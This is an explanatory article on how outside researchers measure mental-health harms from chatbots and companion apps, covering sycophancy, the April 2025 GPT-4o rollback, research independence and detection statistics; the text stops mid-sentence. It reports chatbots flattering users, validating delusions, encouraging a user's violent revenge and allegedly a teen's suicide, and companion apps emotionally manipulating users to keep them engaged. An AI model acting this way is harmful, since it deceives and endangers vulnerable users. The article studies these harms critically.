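# Independent measurement of harms caused by deployed chatbots and companion apps

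## The products, the harms and what makes a study independent

Independent measurement of chatbot harms means that people outside the companies that make chatbots study whether, how and how often these products harm their users. Researchers in psychiatry, psychology and computer science do most of this work, and most of it dates from 2025 and 2026. It developed after newspapers and lawsuits described users who had developed delusional beliefs or died by suicide after weeks or months of conversation with a chatbot.

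These chatbots run on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from a very large body of text and compose replies by predicting likely continuations of what the user has typed. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, point out that the replies can read as empathic or authoritative even when they are not based on comprehension or verified fact.

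A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational AI product sold for any use, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A companion app is a chatbot built around a lasting relationship with a character, such as Replika or Character.AI. The developer is the company that makes and runs either product. People also use general-purpose chatbots for companionship. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) coded 185 reports of harm. Companionship was the most common reason for use, although 68% of the reports concerned ChatGPT and no more than 16 concerned Replika or Character.AI.

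### Who uses chatbots, and for what

ChatGPT alone has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). About half of them used chatbots, about a quarter used them every day and 4% used them almost constantly. ChatGPT reached 44% of adults, up from 34% a year earlier.

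Emotional uses ranked well below the most common ones. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, a chart from the same survey, shows that 42% of adults use a chatbot to search for information, 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five say they get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so 10% is about 27 million people and 4% is nearly 11 million.

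Other polls have found higher figures. The health-policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 16% of US adults had asked a chatbot for mental health information in the past year. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, cite surveys in which 24% of US adults reported using chatbots for mental health and 16% had used AI for companionship, four times Pew's share. Part of the gap must come from wording, since looking up the symptoms of depression differs from confiding in a chatbot, and there is no agreed figure for "emotional use". The popular claim that therapy and companionship are the most common uses of AI looks doubtful. Olisaeloka and colleagues repeat it from a 2025 finding, but search and work were far more common uses among Pew's respondents.

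Figures for companion apps are rougher. The company behind Replika reported more than 40 million users in 2025, a total that may include people who tried the app once and left. In a complaint against Character.AI, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) said the app had more than 20 million monthly users.

### Four matters that researchers measure

Chatbot-associated delusions are delusions that appear or worsen during chatbot use. In psychiatry, a delusion is a fixed belief that persists despite contrary evidence. The press calls this "AI psychosis", but no such diagnosis exists. Olisaeloka and colleagues note that the known accounts describe delusions far more often than hallucinations or disordered thought.

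*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, who began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis and gradually started asking it for advice about himself. Over eight weeks he became severely manic. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025. ChatGPT's replies consistently strengthened the belief. He contacted several politicians, then entered a psychiatric ward. Seven months after discharge he had no symptoms and a full-time job. Østergaard takes the case as support for the view that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The case is suggestive, but an illness that is already under way can also lead a person to use a chatbot heavily,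 and one case is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

A crisis disclosure is a message in which a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intent to harm themselves or others. Researchers ask whether the chatbot's reply discourages the act and points to help, or encourages it. Moore and colleagues read the logs of one user who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and who wrote that he would kill people there or die trying. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him.

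Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for emotional needs to a degree that distresses the user or displaces other parts of life. The best-known example is Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old user of Character.AI. The lawsuit over his death, as summarised in *Lost in Delusion* (2026), alleges that he became dependent on the app and that the chatbot encouraged his suicide in their final exchange. Milder forms are probably more common and certainly harder to see. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), by Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, mentions compulsive use, disrupted sleep, withdrawal from other people and a narrowing of attention around the chatbot, all of which can occur without any overtly unsafe message. The article also acknowledges that many of the benefits people get from chatbots are real.

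Engagement optimisation means designing or training a product to increase how long or how often people use it. Studies of it examine the product more than the user's state of mind. Moore and colleagues cite research in which companion apps used emotional manipulation when users tried to end a conversation. Developers often deny optimising for time spent, and outsiders can rarely observe their intent.

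OpenAI has a clear commercial motive to keep people using ChatGPT. Advertising on ChatGPT reached an annualised $1 billion in revenue within 200 days of its launch. OpenAI says advertising helps keep the free version available and does not influence ChatGPT's answers. Most campaigns use bidding based on clicks or results, so minutes of use do not translate directly into revenue, but people can click on ads only while they are using the app.

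Real cases rarely fit only one of these categories. The man who threatened the AI company was deluded, attached to a chatbot and in crisis at the same time.

### Sycophancy and how training can produce it

Most explanations of these harms rely on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of the merits. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training that can cause it. The developer starts with a model that has already learned to predict text and fine-tunes it on ideal responses written by people or other models. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts, a set of reward signals scores the responses, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals may measure correctness, safety or whether users like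 the reply. The choice and weighting of these signals shape how the finished chatbot behaves.

Suppose a user presents a bad business plan. One reply points out that the sums do not work, and another calls the plan visionary. If users click thumbs-up more often on the second, a signal built from those clicks scores it higher, and training makes similar replies more likely in other conversations too. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. Approval is a fair measure of usefulness most of the time, but not when the user is wrong and would rather not hear it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the same effect, in which responses come to exploit quirks in the people who judge them and look better without being better.

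Olisaeloka and colleagues cite research in which popular models validated users 50% more than humans did, including in potentially harmful situations. They also propose how this validation could lead to delusion. A sycophantic chatbot affirms a distorted belief that a clinician would gently challenge and that friends or family might correct. It sometimes adds a fabricated fact in support, and it is available at any hour. The user's conviction grows, and the next message is more extreme. They call this mechanism provisional and allow that the cycle may begin with the user's illness.

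### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy became a public issue over a few days in the spring of 2025. OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 April and finished the next day. The update combined several changes, meant among other things to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

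Users soon noticed that ChatGPT praised almost anything they proposed. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that it praised even delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday OpenAI had changed the system prompt, the standing instructions for every conversation. On Monday it started a full rollback to an earlier version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours.

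In its formal statement of 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that the update had been "overly flattering or agreeable" and that the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. In a longer post-mortem on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and connected this behaviour with risks to mental health and emotional over-reliance. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

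The most instructive part for outside researchers is OpenAI's account of its testing. The update did well in automated evaluations and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy to check their impressions against. It went ahead because users liked the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Much the same kind of approval had helped make the model sycophantic, so a flattering model ought to do well on such a test.

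OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. The rollback removed one update, but the underlying tendency remained. Moore, Mock and colleagues' *DelusionEval* (2026), which tests newer chatbots on conversations from 18 users who had reported delusional spirals, still found the typical behaviours in August 2026. In November 2025 two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that ranged from dependency to suicide. A month later 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". By then courts and regulators needed evidence that did not come from the companies.

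### What independence consists of

How independent a study is depends on at least four facts, and a study can do well on some and badly on others.

A study's independence depends first on who pays for it. A developer can influence a researcher without giving any instructions, because the researcher may hope for a second grant. Some developers pay in credits for using their models. Independence also depends on who controls the data, since whoever holds the records decides which ones a researcher sees and can cut off access. A funder or data holder may also secure the power to veto publication by contract, which is especially damaging because readers never learn of the studies it stopped. Finally, it matters who chooses the research question, because a company can fund honest research on questions where no answer would hurt it.

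OpenAI's post-mortem meets none of the four criteria for independence, because the company paid for the inquiry, held the data, controlled publication and chose the questions. The document is frank and useful, but outsiders cannot check it because they cannot rerun the A/B test or inspect the reward signals.

The independence of the study by Moore and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, is harder to judge. They analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. In their acknowledgements, they list a National Science Foundation award and several fellowships, including one from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. They also list model credits from OpenAI and Google and a gift from OpenAI. Four-fifths of the chats were with OpenAI's GPT-4o, so they were mainly studying a donor's product. A university gift usually carries fewer obligations than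 a research contract, but they do not disclose the size or terms of this one in the acknowledgements, or state there that OpenAI had no role.

The study looks strong on the other conditions. Users and families supplied the chat logs, some directly and some through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who report harm from AI, so OpenAI could not withhold them. The researchers drew up their own list of behaviours from reading the logs. They also published conclusions that no donor would have asked for, including that the chatbots had sometimes encouraged violence. The study did depend on Google's Gemini model to label the messages, so the team checked a sample of 560 against human judgement.

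In the King's College London study, the first and last authors, Hamilton Morrin and Thomas Pollak, declare OpenAI funding for other mental health research. Morrin and colleagues state that OpenAI had no role in any aspect of this study. Morrin also settled disagreements between the paired clinicians who coded the reports. The pairs agreed 70.8% of the time on the central question, whether a report described delusions, which left Morrin to decide roughly three in ten. Nothing suggests that Morrin favoured OpenAI, but the arrangement shows why readers would want to know about the funding. The published agreement rate also lets them see how much depended on one person's judgement.

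The same study has a second interested party, the Human Line Project, which exists to help people harmed by chatbots and so has reason to want that harm recognised. The group wrote the survey, collected the reports and supplied them, and its chief executive is a co-author. The authors took precautions: King's researchers did the coding and analysis, the group received no fee, and no payment depended on the findings. But the free-text reports remain private, and anyone who wants the coded data needs the data controller's approval.

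A declared tie is a reason to examine a study's design more closely, especially where it relied on judgement, but it does not show that the results are wrong. It is not clear that banning such ties would help, since labelling hundreds of thousands of messages costs money and few researchers yet study mental health and chatbots. A developer's control over data or publication seems a more serious problem, because disclosure does not fix it.

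Both teams avoided that control by going to users instead of companies, but this restricted what they could conclude. Moore and colleagues had to recruit through channels with limited public reach, and every report in the King's study came from someone who had sought out a place to describe harm. Neither team could say how many people had used the same chatbots in the same way without being harmed, a question the developers' records would help to answer.

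## Defining a harm so that it can be counted

Researchers need a rule for deciding which people or messages count as cases before they can say how many users a chatbot has harmed. Few harms in this field have an agreed rule. Often one word covers a bad reply, a distressed user and an injury that the product caused, though each needs different evidence.

Suppose a user writes that the neighbours are sending him messages through the television, and the chatbot agrees. The reply is bad whatever happens next, and anyone who has the transcript can count it. Finding out whether the user is ill takes a questionnaire or a clinical interview. Whether the chatbot made him ill depends on what would have happened if he had never used it, which neither the transcript nor the interview can show. A user may be unaffected by an appalling reply, or fall severely ill after a run of sensible ones.

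Studies often count one thing and report another. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 20,847 US adults in which more frequent AI use was associated with a 30% greater risk of moderate depression. The survey counted distressed people, but it can't show how many of them AI made depressed, because depressed people may turn to chatbots more.

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) points to a California bill that defines excessive sycophancy by its likely effect on the user. The bill calls a chatbot excessively sycophantic if its behaviour is likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". An inspector reading transcripts could not apply that test without already knowing which replies impair people's autonomy, and the bill does not list them.

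### When a belief counts as a delusion

A transcript can show that a user stated a strange belief, but it rarely shows that the belief is fixed, as a delusion must be. The user may be writing fiction, playing a role or testing the chatbot, or may drop the idea when the conversation ends. Sycophancy makes the problem worse, because if the chatbot agreed with everything, the transcript can't show whether the user would have kept the belief when given conflicting evidence.

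A psychiatrist would ask how certain the person is, what might change their mind and how they have been sleeping, and would probably speak to the family. Transcripts of such interviews are much more informative than chat logs. Bowthorpe (2026), in *AI could speed up psychosis assessment process, says study*, reports that researchers at Oxford and King's College London gave transcripts of psychiatric interviews to 11 language models, some of which identified people at high risk of psychosis with around 80% accuracy. But the interviewers were looking for symptoms, whereas a chat log contains only what the user happened to type. Researchers who have only logs therefore do better to count messages that express delusional ideas, as the Stanford-led team did with its list of behaviours, than to try to diagnose users.

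The press label "AI psychosis" is even looser. Psychosis can involve hallucinations or disorganised speech as well as delusions, and it often seriously impairs everyday functioning. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) uses the phrase without making a causal claim. The psychiatrist John Torous said in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that emergency departments and clinics are seeing something very different from what the press describes.

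With Matthew Flathers and Spencer Roux, Torous has proposed replacing the single label with four roles that a chatbot can play in a person's psychosis. Their article appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, and *Characterizing the spiral* summarises the roles:

- **Catalyst:** psychotic symptoms appear for the first time during chatbot use.
- **Amplifier:** the chatbot strengthens symptoms that the person already had.
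- **Coauthor:** the chatbot helps to compose a harmful narrative.
- **Object:** the delusion is about the chatbot itself.

The article opens with a man who broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow after his AI companion had encouraged an assassination plot, according to their laboratory's page at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. A chatbot can play several roles in one case. For the man who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, the chatbot was the object of the delusion, and it became a coauthor when it helped plan his revenge.

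The typology is an improvement, but some of its roles are harder to count than others. A careful reader can often recognise a coauthor or an object from the transcript. Telling a catalyst from an amplifier requires knowing the person's mental state before the first message, and an illness in its early stages may have left no record. This distinction matters most to the public argument because it separates people who would otherwise have stayed well from people who were already becoming ill. Kahlon and colleagues cite a systematic review that found it still unclear whether chatbots can produce psychosis in someone with no existing vulnerability.

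Researchers have so far done more to define these harms than to collect data on them. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on simulated users. Researchers have since begun to sort hospital records by the four roles.

### Attachment, dependence and addiction

Emotional dependence is usually measured by questionnaire. Respondents rate how far they agree with a set of statements, and the researcher adds up the ratings, so the score depends on which statements are included. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes a study whose questionnaires included the item "I think AI is alive" and also asked about failed attempts to cut back. Agreeing with the first shows a tendency to see the chatbot as human, and only the second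 concerns loss of control. A person could easily agree with one and not the other.

Several scales now compete, and they measure different things:

| Scale | What it covers |
|---|---|
| AI Attachment Scale (15 items) | Emotional closeness, using AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for the AI |
| Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale (EHARS) | Anxious and avoidant styles of relating to an AI |
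| Dependence on Artificial Intelligence (DIA) scale | Emotional reliance and maladaptive use among undergraduates |

*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes the first of these, which its developers tested in five studies with 1,259 people. It also argues that a strong bond may support a person's life, and that concern should begin when the person repeatedly cannot adapt to changes in it. Waseda University, where researchers developed EHARS, warns that their results do not show people forming genuine attachments to AI. The description of the DIA scale comes from *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?*

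The name a study gives to a harm often doesn't match what the study measures. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that researchers used "dependence", "addiction" and "reliance" interchangeably. One study of "reliance" was about emotional bonding, and one study of "problematic use" was about plagiarism and cheating. Twenty of the 37 studied college or university students, and almost all relied on surveys. Anyone combining these results has to read the survey questions first, because one paper on "AI dependence" may be about lonely people who talk to Replika all night and another about students who can no longer write an essay unaided.

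The sharpest dispute is over whether attachment to a chatbot is a form of addiction. A team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo reviewed the evidence in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, and Dolan (2026) summarises the review in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*. In psychology, attachment means wanting to stay close to another, turning to them in distress, using them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffering when separated from them. Problematic use means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out the rest of life, or continuing it despite real harm. By these standards, the 12 original studies of robots and chatbots that the team reviewed established neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction.

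Twelve studies are a weak basis for a negative conclusion, and the team's original search logs had not survived, so the set is not exhaustive. There is also evidence against that conclusion. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study in which some users grieved when an update changed their companion's personality, which looks much like distress at separation. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes work by researchers who go further and call AI companions "hyper attachment objects". In one study, Replika users rated their companion as closer than anyone in their lives except a family member.

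For addiction, the main evidence comes from people's own accounts. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes an analysis of 334 Reddit posts against six components of behavioural addiction. Some users could not stop thinking about the chatbot, and some felt anxious when they tried to quit. A separate analysis of 318 posts, which Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* reports, also found all six components:

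- conflict between wanting to continue and feeling bad about it;
- salience, which the researchers took to mean a deepening attachment to bots in place of people;
- withdrawal, or feeling sad or anxious without the chatbot;
- tolerance, or needing more use for the same satisfaction;
- relapse after an attempt to stop;
- use of the chatbot to change one's mood.

These posts show that some people suffer in ways that resemble addiction, but not how many, because people who are content with a chatbot have little reason to write about quitting. The definition of salience also treats growing attachment as a component of addiction, so the researchers are bound to find the two together. Treuer and Incze (2026) defend the addiction framework in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, arguing that an addiction does not require an intoxicating substance. That is true of gambling, but it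 does not establish which chatbot users have lost control.

Attachment and addiction can also occur separately. Dolan mentions a survey of student Replika users in which 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Many of them might score high on attachment without any sign of harm. Conversely, one of the patterns in the UBC analysis was an endless loop of questions and answers, which need not involve any affection for the chatbot. It is safer to count dependence by distress, loss of control and displacement of other activities, and to report closeness separately. Hours of use are a poor substitute, because the same number of hours may be casual fun for one person and the main way of coping for another.

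Asking people also has limits. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) reports a study that found companionship-style behaviour in the conversation logs of 92.9% of students, though only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. The students may have been unaware of their habits or embarrassed by them. The coders may also have counted ordinary friendliness as companionship, in which case the gap is partly a result of how companionship was defined.

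### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy has no single test either, though it should be easier to define because it concerns only the chatbot's replies. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) uses a strict test that puts the same question to the model with and without the user's opinion, and counts the answer as sycophantic only if the opinion changed it. This works well for multiple-choice questions but is harder to use on a real chat log, where nobody saw what the chatbot would have written to a user with no opinion. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) gives a definition that can be applied to a single reply. The user must have expressed or implied a belief or self-image, and the chatbot must have affirmed it at the expense of sound reasoning or appropriate correction. Applying this definition requires someone to judge which correction was appropriate.

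Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours studied into eight types, according to whether the chatbot defers to the user's position or flatters the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or subtly. Forty-four papers studied chatbots openly giving in to the user on a checkable fact. Only five studied chatbots putting the user's comfort first, either by being warm or by withholding unwelcome feedback. This gap matters for mental health, where a chatbot may do the most damage by soothing the user.

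SycEval, which measures whether a model gives in when a user disputes a fact, ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested. ELEPHANT, which measures validation and indirectness in personal advice, ranked Gemini as the least sycophantic. Both results can be right because the tests measure different behaviors, so a headline that calls one chatbot "the most sycophantic" can't be interpreted unless it names the test.

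The same team then asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Although 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, they differed widely on what it includes. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74 on average, but a deferential tone scored only 0.21. The reliability of a single expert's rating was 0.184, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The average of all 106 had a reliability of 0.960, because averaging cancels most of the differences between raters. Most studies have far fewer raters, and by the standard formula for averaged ratings, two of these experts together would reach only about 0.31. Coders who train on a shared set of written rules should do better, but those rules would have to settle large differences over what counts as sycophancy.

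*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) found that none of the sycophancy measures it reviewed were based on asking people how the replies came across to them. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) attempts to fill that gap with a questionnaire that human or automated raters can complete.

### Agreement between raters

Once they have a definition, researchers check whether two people who apply it independently reach the same answers. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which they agree, but when the harm is rare, this percentage can be high even if the definition is poor. In the invented example below, two raters read 100 messages and decide whether the chatbot endorsed a delusion.

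| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Rater A: yes** | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| **Rater A: no** | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| **Total** | 8 | 92 | 100 |

The two raters agreed on 90 of the 100 messages, but 86 of those were messages that neither flagged. Of the 14 messages that at least one rater flagged, they agreed on four.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that luck alone would produce:

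kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Rater A said yes to 10% of messages and Rater B to 8%. If they had answered at random at those rates, both would have said yes to 0.8% of messages (0.10 × 0.08) and no to 82.8% (0.90 × 0.92), so chance agreement is 83.6%. Their actual agreement was 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.836) ÷ (1 − 0.836), or about 0.39. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb, 0.39 is only "fair". If each rater had said yes to half of the messages, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

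A raw agreement percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much agreement chance would produce. Dagnino and colleagues report both 98% agreement and a kappa of 0.95 for their screening of abstracts, which shows that chance accounted for little of the agreement. Ye and colleagues report only that two of them agreed 88.3% of the time when assigning papers to the eight types. Most papers belonged to only one or two types, so the two would often have agreed by chance that a type did not apply. If they counted agreement type by type, their published totals imply a kappa of roughly 0.67, which is respectable but less impressive than 88.3% sounds.

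A high kappa does not make a definition correct, because raters can agree while making the same mistake, such as labeling fantasy role-play as delusion. Kappa also depends on how common troubling messages are in the sample, so a value from a sample that researchers selected to contain many of them may not hold for ordinary conversations, where they are rare.

### Why rare harms are so hard to count

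The scarcity of true cases causes a bigger problem when researchers run an automated detector over a large population. Among a million users, 700 would be true cases if the rate were 0.07%, the share that OpenAI has given for weekly users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector might flag 90% of true cases (its sensitivity) and correctly pass over 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

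| | True cases | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Flagged** | 630 | 9,993 | 10,623 |
| **Not flagged** | 70 | 989,307 | 989,377 |
| **Total** | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

The detector flags about 10,600 people, but only about 630 of them, or one in 17, are real cases. A study that reported the flagged share as the rate would give 1.06%, fifteen times the true rate. The detector wrongly flags only 1% of people without the condition, but there are so many of them that the false positives far outnumber the real cases.

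A less accurate detector, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%, would flag about 200,000 of the million users, of whom 560 would be real cases. Bowthorpe reports similar accuracy for clinical interviews. That accuracy may still help a clinic, where doctors have already referred the patients and a large share of them are at risk.

Epidemiologists have a formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, that recovers the true rate from the apparent one:

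true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here it gives (0.010623 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), which is 0.0007, or 0.07%. The correction is exact because we know the exact specificity in this example. In practice, researchers have to estimate it, and a small error makes the corrected rate badly wrong. The next table keeps the apparent rate at 1.06% and changes only the assumed specificity.

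| Assumed specificity | Corrected rate | Cases per million |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 98.9% | −0.04% | impossible |
| 99.0% | 0.07% | 700 |
| 99.1% | 0.18% | about 1,820 |
| 99.5% | 0.63% | about 6,280 |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the detector's specificity can more than double the estimate or, in the other direction, make the number of patients negative. Few validation studies could rule out such an error. If a team tested the detector on 1,000 people known to be well and it wrongly flagged ten, the 95% confidence interval for specificity would run from about 98.2% to 99.5%. The corrected rate could then be anything from zero to about 0.65%. To estimate the rate to within 50% of its true value, the team would need to test roughly 390,000 people known to be well.

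Even that assumes that specificity is the same across groups, which is doubtful. A detector that rarely wrongly flags recipe requests may often wrongly flag conversations with novelists, religious users and people who enjoy conspiracy stories.

A better approach is to check the people the detector flags. If clinicians assessed a random 500 of the 10,623, they would expect to find about 30 real cases, enough to estimate that between 400 and 850 of all flagged users are real cases. They would need to interview these people, because a transcript alone rarely establishes that someone has a delusion, but an outside team with anonymous logs cannot contact them. The 70 cases the detector missed would be even harder to find, because they make up only one in every 14,000 unflagged users.

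## What developers know about their users and what they publish

A chatbot's developer could do much of the checking that an outside team with anonymous logs cannot. It can link messages to accounts, follow an account for months and count everyone who used the product, including the people who came to no harm. That total is the denominator needed to calculate a rate of harm.

### What a developer holds

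| Record | What outsiders cannot establish without it |
|---|---|
| Complete histories across sessions | Whether a belief or a dependence grew over months of use |
| Total users, by week and by year | What share of users a given number of cases represents |
| Model version and system prompt at each moment | Whether an update made the replies worse |
| Memory contents | Whether the chatbot carried a delusion from one chat into the next |
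| Results of product experiments on live users | Whether a design change caused more distress or longer use |
| Retention figures (how many users come back) | Whether the replies that harm people also bring them back |
| Safety-classifier flags | How often the system noticed a crisis, and what happened next |
| Complaints | When the company first heard of a problem, and from how many people |

Users can give researchers their own chats, but they never had most of the rest.

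Chat histories and memory matter because some risks don't show in a single conversation. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes users who show subtle signs of harmful intent in one chat and make an ordinary-looking request in another. ChatGPT now keeps short "safety summaries" of such signs for a limited time and can use them in later replies. An outsider who read only the second chat would probably classify the request as harmless and would not know whether a safety summary had influenced the reply.

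Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for The New York Times, that OpenAI called its sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 HH. OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to comparable groups of live users, and four employees said that users given HH were more likely to come back daily. The same test could have shown whether HH caused more distress. By the standard formula, about 34,000 users in each group, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, would usually be enough to detect a doubling of a rare sign of distress from 0.07% to 0.14%. But OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for self-harm or psychological distress.

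The rollback restored a March version called GG, itself one of the updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. GG and the version it replaced were both named GPT-4o, so a researcher with a transcript from late April 2025 can't tell from the name which one produced it and needs version records to find out.

Early warnings came in March 2025, when Altman and other OpenAI leaders received strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. OpenAI has since described an internal tool that sorts millions of support tickets by theme and shows how common each theme is, so it could probably count such messages now. It also flags safety concerns using classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, combined with human review (OpenAI, 2025). That review may be limited,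 since Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

Developers have the chat records that hospitals lack, but they seldom know a user's diagnosis or what happened after the chat ended. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, notes that ChatGPT did not collect users' gender. Anthropic, which makes Claude, keeps ordinary chats for a limited period, and privacy restrictions confined *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) to single conversations.

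### OpenAI's weekly figures

The best-known numbers in this field come from one company announcement, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated the percentage of users who showed each of three kinds of warning sign in a given week. The last column below applies those percentages to 800 million weekly users.

| Sign | Weekly users | Messages | People per week |
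|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The message share for suicide is broader than the user share, because it also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

OpenAI gave only the percentages. Hill and Valentino-DeVries and the Australian Psychological Society published head counts, which come from multiplying the percentages by the number of users (0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000). The sizes of the three groups can't be added to get a total, because one user may show several signs. The groups include at least 1.2 million people a week, if the smaller groups fall entirely inside the largest, and at most about 3 million, if nobody belongs to more than one.

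Converting 560,000 people a week into a yearly number requires knowing how many of them reappear from week to week. At a constant rate, the weekly counts add up to about 29 million over 52 weeks. The yearly number would be 560,000 people if the same people showed signs every week, about 7 million if each person showed signs in four weeks on average, and about 29 million if each showed signs in only one week. OpenAI could find the yearly number by counting distinct accounts over a year, but outsiders have no way to narrow the range.

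A yearly rate would also need a larger denominator, since more people use ChatGPT at some point in a year than in any one week. Weekly figures give more weight to frequent users, because someone who opens the app every day is counted every week, while someone who opens it once a month is counted about one week in four.

OpenAI's percentages describe what users wrote, not whether ChatGPT harmed them. A man who was already manic when he opened the app counts as a case even if ChatGPT persuades him to call his doctor. Many users would have been ill anyway. Roughly 0.3% of people worldwide have schizophrenia, or about 2.4 million in a typical group of 800 million. OpenAI's 0.07% looks low by comparison, perhaps because most people with a psychotic illness do not reveal it to a chatbot in any given week.

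Some mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. They are right to warn that this many users might be susceptible, but their figure doesn't contradict OpenAI's 0.07%, which is the share of users who showed signs in a particular week.

The date of the sample is a bigger problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's safety team analysed conversations that took place after GPT-5 was released in August 2025. GPT-5 validated users less than GPT-4o had and pushed back against delusional ideas. The figure therefore leaves out the spring and early summer of 2025, when GPT-4o was the default and many of the reported crises took place. OpenAI could still run its classifier on chats from those months, if it has kept them.

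#### Checking the classifier

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to trade precision against recall. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall is another name for a detector's sensitivity. If 560,000 is the raw number of flagged users, anyone with both numbers could correct it:

true cases = flagged users × precision ÷ recall

With a precision of 50% and a recall of 80%, the true number would be 350,000. With a precision of 80% and a recall of 40%, it would be 1.12 million. OpenAI published neither number, and did not explain whether it had already corrected the 0.07%. Outsiders would also need to know:

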